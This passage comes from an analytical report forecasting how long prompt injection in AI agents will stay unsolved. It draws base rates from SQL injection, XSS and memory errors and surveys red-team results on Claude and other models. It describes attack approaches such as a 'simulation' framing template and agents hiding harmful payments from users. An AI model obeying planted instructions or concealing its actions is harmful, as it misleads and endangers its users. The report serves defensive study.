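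Google had already used the same idea internally. Christoph Kern, one of its security engineers, described the method in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014). Google's libraries use a separate data type for text that is safe to display. If a programmer tries to put ordinary text on a page without encoding it, the program won't compile. Security reviewers can then concentrate on the small amount of code that creates the safe type instead of inspecting every page.

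Google (2024) says this safe-by-default approach has been remarkably successful at eliminating XSS. The post gives no counts for XSS, so it is weaker evidence than the figures Google has published for memory errors. Google is also unusually able to enforce such a rule because it can change the libraries and compilers that all its programmers use, while a small business with an old website and a dozen plugins has nobody who could do that.

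### Rankings and repeated mistakes

Two public rankings track these flaws over time. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes one of them every few years, listing the ten most serious risks to web applications. It based the later editions on both test data and a survey of practitioners. The list's "injection" category includes SQL injection and similar attacks on other kinds of commands.

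| OWASP edition | Injection | XSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6th | 4th |
| 2007 | 2nd | 1st |
| 2010 | 1st | 2nd |
| 2013 | 1st | 3rd |
| 2017 | 1st | 7th |
| 2021 | 3rd | Part of injection |
| 2025 | 5th | Part of injection |

The CWE Top 25 suggests the opposite. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, compiles the list from public vulnerability records and scores each type of flaw by frequency and severity. SQL injection was sixth in 2019, third in 2022 and second in 2025. XSS was second in 2019 and first in 2025.

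Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. OWASP ranks broad categories by their importance to web applications, and a category can slip down the list only because others, such as faulty access controls, have grown. MITRE's records cover all published vulnerabilities, and a large share of the recent ones are in plugins for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. Volunteers and small firms write many of these plugins. A site with modern tools and professional developers may therefore have far fewer of these flaws than in 2005, even as the total number that researchers report keeps rising.

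The rankings also don't give rates, such as the fraction of websites that contain an exploitable SQL injection flaw in a given year, which a forecaster would want to know. They do show that both flaws remained common enough in 2025 to rank near the top of a list that covers every type of software weakness.

*Quo Vadis?* (Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda, 2011) examined about a decade of public reports of XSS and SQL injection to see whether better awareness had reduced these flaws. Attacks should have become more complex if developers had learned to avoid simple mistakes, but the study found no significant change in complexity, and many of the flaws were still simple. It concluded that developers either did not know about the problem or could not apply the remedies, and it called for languages and platforms that would make applications secure by design.

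In a 2012 follow-up, Scholte and colleagues examined more than 7,000 reports to see what would have prevented the flaws. Simple checks on the type of data, such as checking that a number contains only digits, would have stopped most of the SQL injection and a good deal of the XSS. The *Phrack* article had recommended that check in 1998. These studies end before the newer toolkits became widespread, so we can learn little from them about developers today. But they are good evidence that a decade of publicity achieved little while safety still depended on the programmer rather than the tools.

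### Memory errors

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it should not touch. Languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to prevent this. Two lines of C are enough to show the problem:

`char name[8];`
`gets(name);`

The first line reserves space for eight characters. The `gets` function then copies in whatever the user sends, up to the end of the line, without checking that it fits. Longer input overwrites the adjacent memory, an error called a buffer overflow. Nearby memory also holds the address of the instruction to run when the current task finishes. An attacker who sends text of the right length can replace that address with one of their choosing and make the computer run their own code. Another common memory error, called use-after-free, occurs when a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other uses.

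James Anderson described the overflow problem in a report for the US Air Force in 1972. It became widely known in November 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that spread by itself across the early internet. The worm spread partly by sending too much text to a network service that read its input with `gets`. By common estimates it infected several thousand machines, a sizeable part of the internet at the time. The C standards committee removed `gets` from the standard in 2011, 23 years after the worm.

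Removing one function could not solve the problem, because programmers can make the same mistake in many other ways in C. For most of the time since the Morris worm, the industry has instead tried to make memory errors harder to exploit. A compiler can place a secret number, called a canary, next to the stored address and stop the program if the number changes. StackGuard introduced this technique in 1998. Operating systems also began to mark areas of memory that hold data so that the processor would not run their contents as code. Microsoft brought this protection to ordinary Windows users in 2004. A third technique puts a program's parts at random places in memory, so that attackers don't know which address to target.

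Attackers found ways around each of these protections. When they could not run their own code, they strung together fragments of code already in the program. When they did not know the addresses, they looked for another flaw to reveal one. The protections still made attacks slower and more expensive, but left the memory errors in place.

Google divides this history into generations: patching flaws after someone finds them, making them harder to exploit, and searching for them before attackers do. To search for flaws, programmers use fuzzing, which feeds software huge amounts of random input until something breaks. Google says researchers have still found vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code. The company concludes that all these methods helped but did not reduce risk to an acceptable level, and that their costs keep growing.

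Languages that prevent memory errors had existed for decades. ALGOL compilers were checking array bounds in the 1960s, and Java made automatic memory management widespread in the 1990s. A memory-safe language checks each memory access, so excess input causes an error message or a crash instead of letting an attacker take control. But the checks and automatic memory clean-up slowed programs down, and developers of operating systems and browsers would not accept the slowdown. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, makes most of its checks while compiling the program. It was the first memory-safe language that large companies widely accepted as a replacement for C and C++ in such software.

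More than half of critical open-source projects still use memory-unsafe languages, according to a report by the FBI and CISA cited by Cybersecurity Dive. CISA has estimated that memory errors cause two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in code written in these languages. If every project had to rewrite its code before the number of these vulnerabilities fell, the decline would take decades.

### Android and the decay of old vulnerabilities

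Google's Android operating system shows that memory errors can be brought under control without rewriting most existing code. Around 2019 the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust, and left most of the existing C and C++ alone. Memory errors then made up a falling share of Android's reported vulnerabilities.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
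|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not given |

The figures come from Google (2022), Google's 2024 post, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which gave the latest share in November 2025. Memory errors' share of vulnerabilities fell partly because other kinds of flaw became more common. Dividing the counts by the shares gives a total of about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 236 in 2022, so flaws other than memory errors roughly doubled, from 70 to 151. But the number of memory errors also fell, by 84% between 2019 and the projection for 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023.

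Memory errors are unusually dangerous, so their decline matters more than an equal decline in other vulnerabilities would. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those with the highest severity rating. They accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have exploited over the previous few years.

How can the total fall so quickly when most of the old code is still there? The answer is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. Programmers keep finding and fixing flaws, so the ones in any given piece of code become rarer as it ages. Google describes this as exponential decay. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share of an original batch that remains after t years is

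share remaining = e^(−t/λ).

Google estimates that the density of flaws in Android and the Chromium browser is 7.4 times lower in five-year-old code than in new code. This corresponds to an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, or a half-life of about 21 months. A broader study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues gives a factor of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of 4.1 years, or a half-life of almost three years.

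Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors a year, each error survives for 2.5 years on average, and fixes keep pace with additions. The software then contains about 250 undiscovered errors at any time. If all new code is safe from then on, and programmers change the old code only to fix it, about 34 errors remain after five years. If only half the new code is safe, about 142 remain after five years, and the number eventually levels off at about 125. Rewriting the oldest code would achieve much less for the same effort, because most of its errors have already been fixed.

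Google simulated a gradual move to safe languages over ten years, in a codebase that doubles in size every six. Vulnerabilities drop sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code has grown. Android's actual vulnerabilities fell somewhat faster than in the simulation, perhaps because the team also made its C and C++ code safer.

Google acknowledges that the correlation does not prove the new languages caused the fall, and it introduced better fuzzing and other protections during the same period. It argues that these cannot explain most of the change, because other projects adopted similar tools without seeing a similar decline. Vander Stoep's estimates for Android support this argument, with 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust and about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

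The estimate for Rust is based on one error in about 5 million lines, which the team caught before release. That is a small sample, but even if five more such errors were waiting to be found, the rate would be more than 800 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison favours Rust a little, since researchers have had much longer to find errors in the older code. Android's hardened memory allocator, an older protection, would have kept attackers from exploiting the Rust error.

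Rust spread partly because it saved programmers work. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and had to roll back medium and large changes about a quarter as often. By 2025 they were adding slightly more Rust than C++. Parameterised queries and automatic escaping also save work, because programmers no longer have to handle quotation marks and tags by hand. Stack canaries and address randomisation add overhead without saving programmers any work.

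A weakness of the theory of decay is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that somebody has found. Old code may contain others that nobody has looked for in the right way. A better search method could then find many at once, and reports would jump even as the number of hidden flaws fell.

Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Google fixed more than 200 Android flaws of all kinds in a single month, compared with around 20 a month between 2019 and 2022. If a fifth of them were memory errors, that would be about 40 in one month, more than Google projected for the whole of 2024. The actual share for that month is unknown, and the two totals may not cover the same parts of Android. Still, a memory-error share below 20% in 2025 does not guarantee that the number of memory errors will keep falling every year.

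### From an available fix to a rare flaw

For all three flaws, people took much longer to adopt a fix than to develop one, and in some cases the fix already existed. The exception is low-level software, where programmers had no memory-safe language they considered fast enough until 27 years after the Morris worm. Once a single organisation made the safe method its default, its flaws declined within years rather than decades. Android's memory errors, for example, fell by more than half within three years of its change in policy.

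The table gives the years for each step. "Rare in use" means rare across the software industry. None of the three flaws had become that rare by 2025, so the last row gives a minimum for each.

| | SQL injection | XSS | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | 1998 | 2000, under that name | 1972; widely known from 1988 |
| A fix exists | 1992, parameters | 2000, encoding by hand | 1960s, bounds checks; 2015, Rust for low-level software |
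| Fix is the default in common tools | 2005 (Django) to 2015 (PHP drops its old functions) | 2008 (Django) to 2013 (React) | 1990s for applications (Java); 2022 for most new Android code |
| Measurable decline | No lasting decline across the industry | Reported inside Google | Android, 2019 to 2022 |
| Latest major breach or prevalence | MOVEit, 2023; 2nd in the CWE Top 25 for 2025 | 1st in the CWE Top 25 for 2025 | Below 20% of Android vulnerabilities in 2025 |
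| Lag from description to a fix | None | None | None for most applications; 27 years from the Morris worm for low-level software |
| Lag from description to rare in use | More than 27 years | More than 25 years | More than 37 years from the Morris worm |

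## Turning past cases into a base rate

A base rate describes how often, or how quickly, something has happened in comparable cases. The lags for SQL injection, cross-site scripting (XSS) and memory errors can provide a base rate for prompt injection, expressed as the probability that developers will have brought it under control by a given future date. The estimate depends heavily on what "under control" means and on whether these older flaws are the right comparison.

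### Setting the clock

A sensible starting point for each lag is the year the flaw became widely known, which was 1988 for memory errors, 1998 for SQL injection and 2000 for XSS. For prompt injection it is 2022, when Willison named it.

Each lag also needs a finishing event, which could be when a reliable fix exists, when common tools apply the fix by default, or when the flaw becomes rare across the software industry. The last is the hardest to date because nobody has agreed on a threshold for "rare". For instance, *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) notes that OWASP last gave XSS its own category in 2017. This doesn't show that XSS had become rare, because OWASP merged it into the injection category in the next edition.

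None of the three flaws had become rare by 2025. Leaving them out would bias the base rate toward shorter waits, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. A wait of at least 27 years is still evidence, even if nobody knows when it will end. Prompt injection is also unfinished, and Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

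### From lags to probabilities

The simplest model assumes that every flaw has the same constant rate of being resolved, λ per year. The probability that a flaw is still unresolved after t years is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so a forecaster has to average over its possible values, giving more weight to those that better fit the past cases.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show how to do this. Laplace's original rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), after S successes in T trials. This causes trouble when the data are years of waiting, because the answer depends on what counts as a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of ten more quiet years is 2/3 if a decade is one trial, but 11/21 if each year is a trial. Sevilla and Erdil's version gives 1/2 whatever the unit:

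P(no finish in the next t years) = (T / (T + t))^(S+1)

S is the number of cases that have finished, and T is the total number of years waited across all cases, finished or not. The formula is the average of e^(−λt) over all possible λ, with each λ weighted by λ^S e^(−λT), which is proportional to the probability of S finishes in T years. The 1 in the exponent has the same effect as one more finished case, a "virtual success". Without it, a forecaster who had never seen a flaw finish would have to conclude that none ever will.

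Suppose the finishing event is "rare across the industry". The three flaws had waited 27, 25 and 37 years by 2025, a total of 89, and none had finished. So the chance that a newly named flaw is still common after t years is 89/(89 + t). Prompt injection has already lasted four years, and the forecast has to take that into account. Dividing the chance of lasting 4 + t years by the chance of lasting four gives

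(89 / (93 + t)) ÷ (89 / 93) = 93 / (93 + t).

This probability falls to one half after 93 years, so the median date is 2119. The four years since 2022 count the same as four more years of waiting in the other cases. The choice of starting event matters little. Measuring the memory-error case from 1972, when Anderson first described such errors, would add only 16 years to the median.

The choice of finishing event matters far more. The table repeats the calculation for other finishing events. For "default in common tools", the later dates from the previous section give lags of 17, 13 and 34 years. For "a fix exists", the lags are zero for SQL injection and XSS, and 27 years for memory errors in low-level software.

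| Finishing event | Finished cases (S) | Years waited (T) | Median date | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare across the industry | 0 | 93 | 2119 | 10% |
| Rare, counting SQL injection as finished in 2020 | 1 | 88 | 2063 | 19% |
| Default in common tools | 3 | 68 | 2039 | 42% |
| A fix exists | 3 | 31 | 2032 | 67% |
| A fix exists, using memory errors only | 1 | 31 | 2039 | 43% |

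Changing the criterion from "rare across the industry" to "a fix exists" moves the median from 2119 to 2032. That is probably too early, because SQL injection and XSS had fixes from the start and so don't show how long inventing one takes. Prompt injection has also already gone four years without a fix inside the model. Memory errors are the only past case in which the fix came later, and using them alone gives a median of 2039.

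### How little three cases can support

The row that counts SQL injection as finished is there because sources disagree about whether it is. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. But MITRE ranked it second among all software weaknesses in 2025, which suggests otherwise. If David C is right and the flaw became rare in about 2020, this one case moves the median 56 years earlier, from 2119 to 2063.

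The virtual success matters even more. With no finished cases, it alone determines the estimate of how soon one will finish, and adding half a success instead of a whole one raises the median from 93 years to 279. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is unreliable when data are scarce and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. Even if the rule is reliable here, the "rare" calculation gives a 10% chance that prompt injection will be rare by early 2037 and a 10% chance that this will take more than 800 years.

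The cases aren't independent either. Many of the same companies and programmers dealt with all three flaws, so the cases provide less information than three independent ones would. Using a single base rate also means assuming that a flaw has the same chance of becoming rare every year. That chance is probably close to zero in the first few years, before any fix has spread, and higher later, but three cases are too few to estimate how it changes.

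Forecasters can draw only modest conclusions from these numbers. Anyone who gives a 95% chance that prompt injection will be rare across the industry by 2030 needs very good evidence that this flaw differs from the older ones. The same history isn't enough to tell whether the chance by 2036 is 10% or 20%.

The event that matters for deployment is also narrower than any in the table, since it requires only one available agent to meet the threshold for one use. Banks could offer accounts online throughout the 2000s, while injection flaws (including SQL injection) and XSS were near the top of OWASP's list, because a bank could protect its own site, limit transfers and refund customers. However, a fix protects people only once it is in use. "Default in common tools" is therefore the closest match, and a median around 2039, with a 42% chance by the end of 2036, is a reasonable starting point.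 The combined forecast later in the report adjusts it for what is known about agents in particular.

### Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw?

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of SQL injection and XSS, because in all of them untrusted input changes what an application does. David C agrees that they look alike but considers the comparison dangerous, because it leads developers to expect the same kind of cure. His argument runs as follows:

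1. In a database, instructions and data are different things. An instruction is something the database does, and data is something it stores or uses.
2. The reliable fixes for older flaws enforce this difference. With a parameterised query, the database can never interpret a visitor's text as an instruction. Some ARM processors similarly tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides "approve this CV" in a CV, the model processes those words in the same way as the recruiter's request.
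4. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text therefore try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. They can reduce the risk, but there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove it as parameterised queries can for SQL injection.

He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he thinks they can only limit what a language model is able to do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

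Measurements by Zverev and colleagues support the third step. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites them as showing that current models don't reliably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor extra training fixes this. The probes that Ye and colleagues used also support this step. But this evidence is only about current models. Somebody may yet design one that receives instructions through a separate channel, which is presumably why David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully fixed, rather than that it can't be.

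His conclusion also allows for high-stakes use, because a risk can become acceptable without disappearing. This argument is weaker for the critical-actions tier, because a model that can always be confused will not meet that tier's limits without other safeguards.

A better reply for that tier is that the boundary can be outside the model. Ordinary software can check each action before it takes effect and refuse to pay a new payee because of an email, whatever the model outputs. David C recommends safeguards of this kind. He likes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that reduces a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it reads. Under that rule, an agent that reads a stranger's email has no more power over the user's bank account than the stranger does.

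Narisetty and colleagues argue that the older flaws support this approach, since detecting bad input failed and changing the structure worked. In their experiment, software that checked an agent's actions reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around the checks succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the experiment was small, with one weak model and only one template for attacks written to get around the checks. The researchers point out that the evidence for such defences comes mostly from static tests, which also made earlier defences look strong until attackers adapted.

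If limits outside the model count as the fix, a fix has existed in prototype since about 2025, when researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs. Common tools have yet to adopt it. Adoption took 17 years for SQL injection, 13 for XSS and 7 for low-level memory errors, counting from when both the flaw and a practical fix were known. The figure for memory errors runs from Rust's release until the fix reached most new Android code. Adding one year for agents gives S = 3 and T = 38, and a median of about 2034. Counting outside limits as the fix would therefore bring the median forward by about five years, but the wait would still be long, since programmers took years to adopt even fixes that worked perfectly.

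### Less hopeful comparisons

SQL injection, XSS and low-level memory errors eventually got a reliable fix. A fair reference class should also include problems that never got one, especially those in which an attacker fools a system that relies on judgement.

**Adversarial examples.** In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make an image-recognition model mistake one object for another. The problem remains thirteen years later. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist such changes. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most resistant model labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker could slightly alter each pixel. Resistance also came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, of which the best ordinary model labelled 99.5% correctly.

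Adversarial images are in some ways an easier problem than prompt injection. The attacker may change each pixel by only a small, fixed amount, whereas someone planting text in a web page can write anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give this as one reason why securing language models is harder. They also point out that success was easy to define for images, while people have to judge what a language model has done. They caution that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. A later version has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

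The argument from adversarial images is persuasive about models but less so about agents. Usually nothing outside an image model can check the label it gives a photograph, whereas ordinary software can compare a payment's amount and recipient with a list. Adversarial images have also caused few known losses, so companies have had little reason to accept lower accuracy in exchange for resistance to them.

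**Phishing.** Criminals were tricking AOL customers into revealing their passwords by the mid-1990s. About 30 years later, simulated phishing still fooled hospital staff in San Diego, and training them, the equivalent of training a model, barely helped. Physical security keys have worked much better because they won't log in to a fake site even if it fools their owner. Google reported in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of employees' work accounts since it began requiring keys in early 2017. But most people still don't use them, and they don't protect someone whom a thief persuades to send money.

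An Office macro is a small program inside a document. The Concept virus spread through Word macros in 1995, and Melissa overwhelmed company email systems in 1999. For years Microsoft relied mainly on warnings that users could click through. In 2022 it began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, and many criminals switched to other kinds of file. A safe default therefore took 27 years, even though Microsoft alone controlled the setting. Many businesses depended on macros, and blocking them would have broken their work.

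Adding these cases to the "default in common tools" calculation gives four finished cases and 138 years of waiting, with phishing and adversarial examples still unfinished. The median moves from 2039 to 2047, and the chance by the end of 2036 falls from 42% to 30%.

This selection may be too pessimistic, because people remember the flaws that lasted. Telephone networks once sent control tones along the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could imitate the tones could make free calls. Phone companies eventually fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, and few people now discuss it. Many other successful fixes may have been forgotten too.

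However, wider data don't suggest that most flaws went away. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (Gueye and Mell, 2021) examined more than 118,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 2005 to 2019. Throughout that period, most could be exploited over a network, were easy to attack and required no login. The study compared the characteristics of reported flaws, not the number per program, so it can't show how quickly any one kind declined. But the mix barely changed, and it should have changed if the industry had learned to avoid simple remote flaws.

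### Could this time be faster?

Agents have one clear advantage over websites in 2000. A handful of companies run the leading web agents and can update every user's copy at once, whereas millions of separate programmers wrote those websites. Central changes have worked quickly before. *SoK* (2026), a study of security flaws in browsers, found that reports of flaws in user-interface code peaked in 2022 and then collapsed after a single protection, MiraclePtr, was deployed, without major changes to the code.

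*Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (2023) describes a similar decline in programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Possible integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage space, became less common as programmers adopted safe arithmetic libraries and the compiler began adding checks automatically. At the end of the period studied, automatic tools still flagged about 20% of distinct programs for such errors, but mostly didn't confirm that they were exploitable.

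The history of macros shows that central control has limits, because a company that can protect everyone at once may still hesitate if the protection makes its product less useful. Agent developers face the same choice, because an agent that can't act on anything it reads in an email is safer but can do much less. Central control should therefore shorten the wait once developers have a defence that customers will tolerate, but it does less to help them develop one.

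Official advice has also come early. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model, and to restrict each agent's network access and credentials to what its task requires. This is encouraging, but it should not shorten the forecast by many years, since CERT's equally early advice on XSS did not make that flaw rare.

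AI could bring the date forward or delay it. Developers can use programs like the one Chen and colleagues built to find successful injections before criminals do, and they can test each new version far more thoroughly than human red-teamers could. But attackers can automate the same work, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing tools for it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that AI is uncovering and exploiting weaknesses that British organisations have left in place for years.

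Defenders probably gain more from automation when they control the only copy of the system and can limit how often outsiders probe it. If attackers can download an agent's model and practise on it in private, they gain more. So the net effect on security is likely to be better for large commercial agents than for agents that companies build from downloadable models and rarely update.

The best reason to expect slower progress is that agents keep gaining permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that new abilities and new openings for attack have repeatedly outpaced defences. They count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools to agents through one common standard. In older software, new features tend to be followed by more reported flaws. Reports of flaws in WebAssembly, a way of running fast programs inside a browser, stayed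 in single digits each year through 2023 and then rose to 37 in 2024. *SoK* links the rise to several new features.

As in Android, old code becomes safer with age. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study of the OpenBSD operating system in which reports of flaws in the original code became significantly less frequent over 7.5 years, but new code kept adding flaws.

This matters less for a forecast that fixes the agent's permissions in advance. If the agent can read one inbox and pay invoices only to approved suppliers, new abilities elsewhere don't make it harder to secure, and central updates could plausibly move the date to a few years before the 2039 median. For an agent with open-ended access to its user's accounts, the 2047 median from the wider set of cases is the better starting point, because each year's product adds abilities that attackers can target.

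## What red-team tests of current agents show

The base rates so far come from other kinds of software. Red-team tests measure the agents themselves, and they supply the second factor in the expected-loss formula, the chance that an attack succeeds once an agent has read it. Anthropic's Claude models have the most detailed published record. They became much harder to hijack between late 2025 and September 2026, but it is difficult to say how much harder because results vary widely between tests. In tests published within three months of each other, Claude Opus 5 resisted all 1,290 attempts to hijack it in a browser with safeguards on, but 91% of attempts succeeded in a coding test with safeguards off.

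### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming, ran the three-week public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. Each of the 41 scenarios involved a tool-use agent, a coding agent or a computer-use agent. Tool-use agents call services such as a shop or an inbox directly. Computer-use agents, which are the most similar to web agents, look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard.

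Participants saw how the agent responded to each attempt before choosing which attempts to submit for judging. In most scenarios, a submission passed only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it. The researchers calculated the success rate by dividing the number of submissions that passed by the number of all attempts, including those that nobody submitted.

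Competition participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total, and attacked every model successfully at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main part of the competition, participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Under the second check, an attack fails if the agent sends the money and then mentions it, even though the user may read about the payment too late to stop it. The success rates are therefore lower than they would be in a test of theft alone. When Opus 4.5 carried out a harmful action, it hid the action well enough to pass this check about 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts,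 and Gemini in about 16%. For an agent that makes payments, these estimates are more relevant than the success rates.

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model throughout the competition, so participants did not run out of working attacks, even against the most resistant models. A few skilled people also had a large influence, so a competition's results depend partly on who enters. Four of the five most reusable attack templates each came from a single participant. The most successful template presented the situation to the agent as a simulation and, with small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

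The researchers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A collection of mostly attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it would be against someone who targets it.

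More capable models were not reliably more secure. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science exam and ASR was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. A model's developer predicted its ASR better than its ability did. So a forecaster can't assume that agents will become secure just because AI is improving quickly.

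### Claude in the browser

The table covers three of the browser tests that Anthropic has published since November 2025. All three count only attacks that the agent read. The figures are attempt-level ASR. Where Anthropic reported it, the table also gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With the strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
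| November 2025, 100 attempts per scenario | Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 scenarios) | 0.08% (1) |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% |
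| September 2026, 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2) | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7) | 0% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10) | 0% |

The table does not show a trend over time, because the tests differed. An automated attacker produced the attacks in the 2025 test, while professional red-teamers produced those in 2026. Opus 4.8's much higher rate therefore does not necessarily mean it is easier to hijack than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six months earlier. The July and September tests also differ. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, yet their rates were 6.04% and 29.7%.

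Models can be compared fairly only within the same test. In July, the attempt-level ASR for Opus 4.8 was more than eight times that for Opus 5, which was released about two months later. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest rate in both July and September, and Fable 5.1 did no better than Opus 5.

Safeguards have reduced attack success rates in browser tests more consistently than new models have. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had identical rates without safeguards. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered both rates to just under 11%, and its improved ones lowered them to about 2%. By July 2026 the strongest setting was auto mode, which combines detectors for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from about 406 to one.

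The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in 129 scenarios. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, red-teamers developed the attacks in the September test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. For the newer models, this is effectively a static test. It shows that auto mode stops a collection of good attacks designed for another target, but not how well it would stop someone who could practise against auto mode itself.

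A live bug bounty, in which people attack the newest model directly for rewards, would help answer that. Anthropic reported bounty results in earlier system cards, but was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

### Claude with a whole computer, and with code

Anthropic tests computer use and coding with Shade, an attack program made by Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through automated search, reinforcement learning and advice from people, and makes 200 attempts in each scenario. The next table shows the attempt-level ASR with extended reasoning on, and then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Results labeled "Probes" use the detectors for planted instructions but not the classifier that blocks actions.

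| Model and date of test | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15) |
| Mythos 5, July | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) |
| Sonnet 5, July | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) |
| Opus 5, July | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
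| Opus 5, September | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) |
| Fable 5, September | 2.50% (6) | 1.93% (5) | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |

Computer use shows the steadiest improvement. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, which matches 11 out of 14. If these were the same 14 scenarios, the number attackers could break fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to seven for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5 in about five months. Fourteen scenarios are very few, though, so the difference between one for Opus 5 and two for Fable 5.1 is not meaningful.

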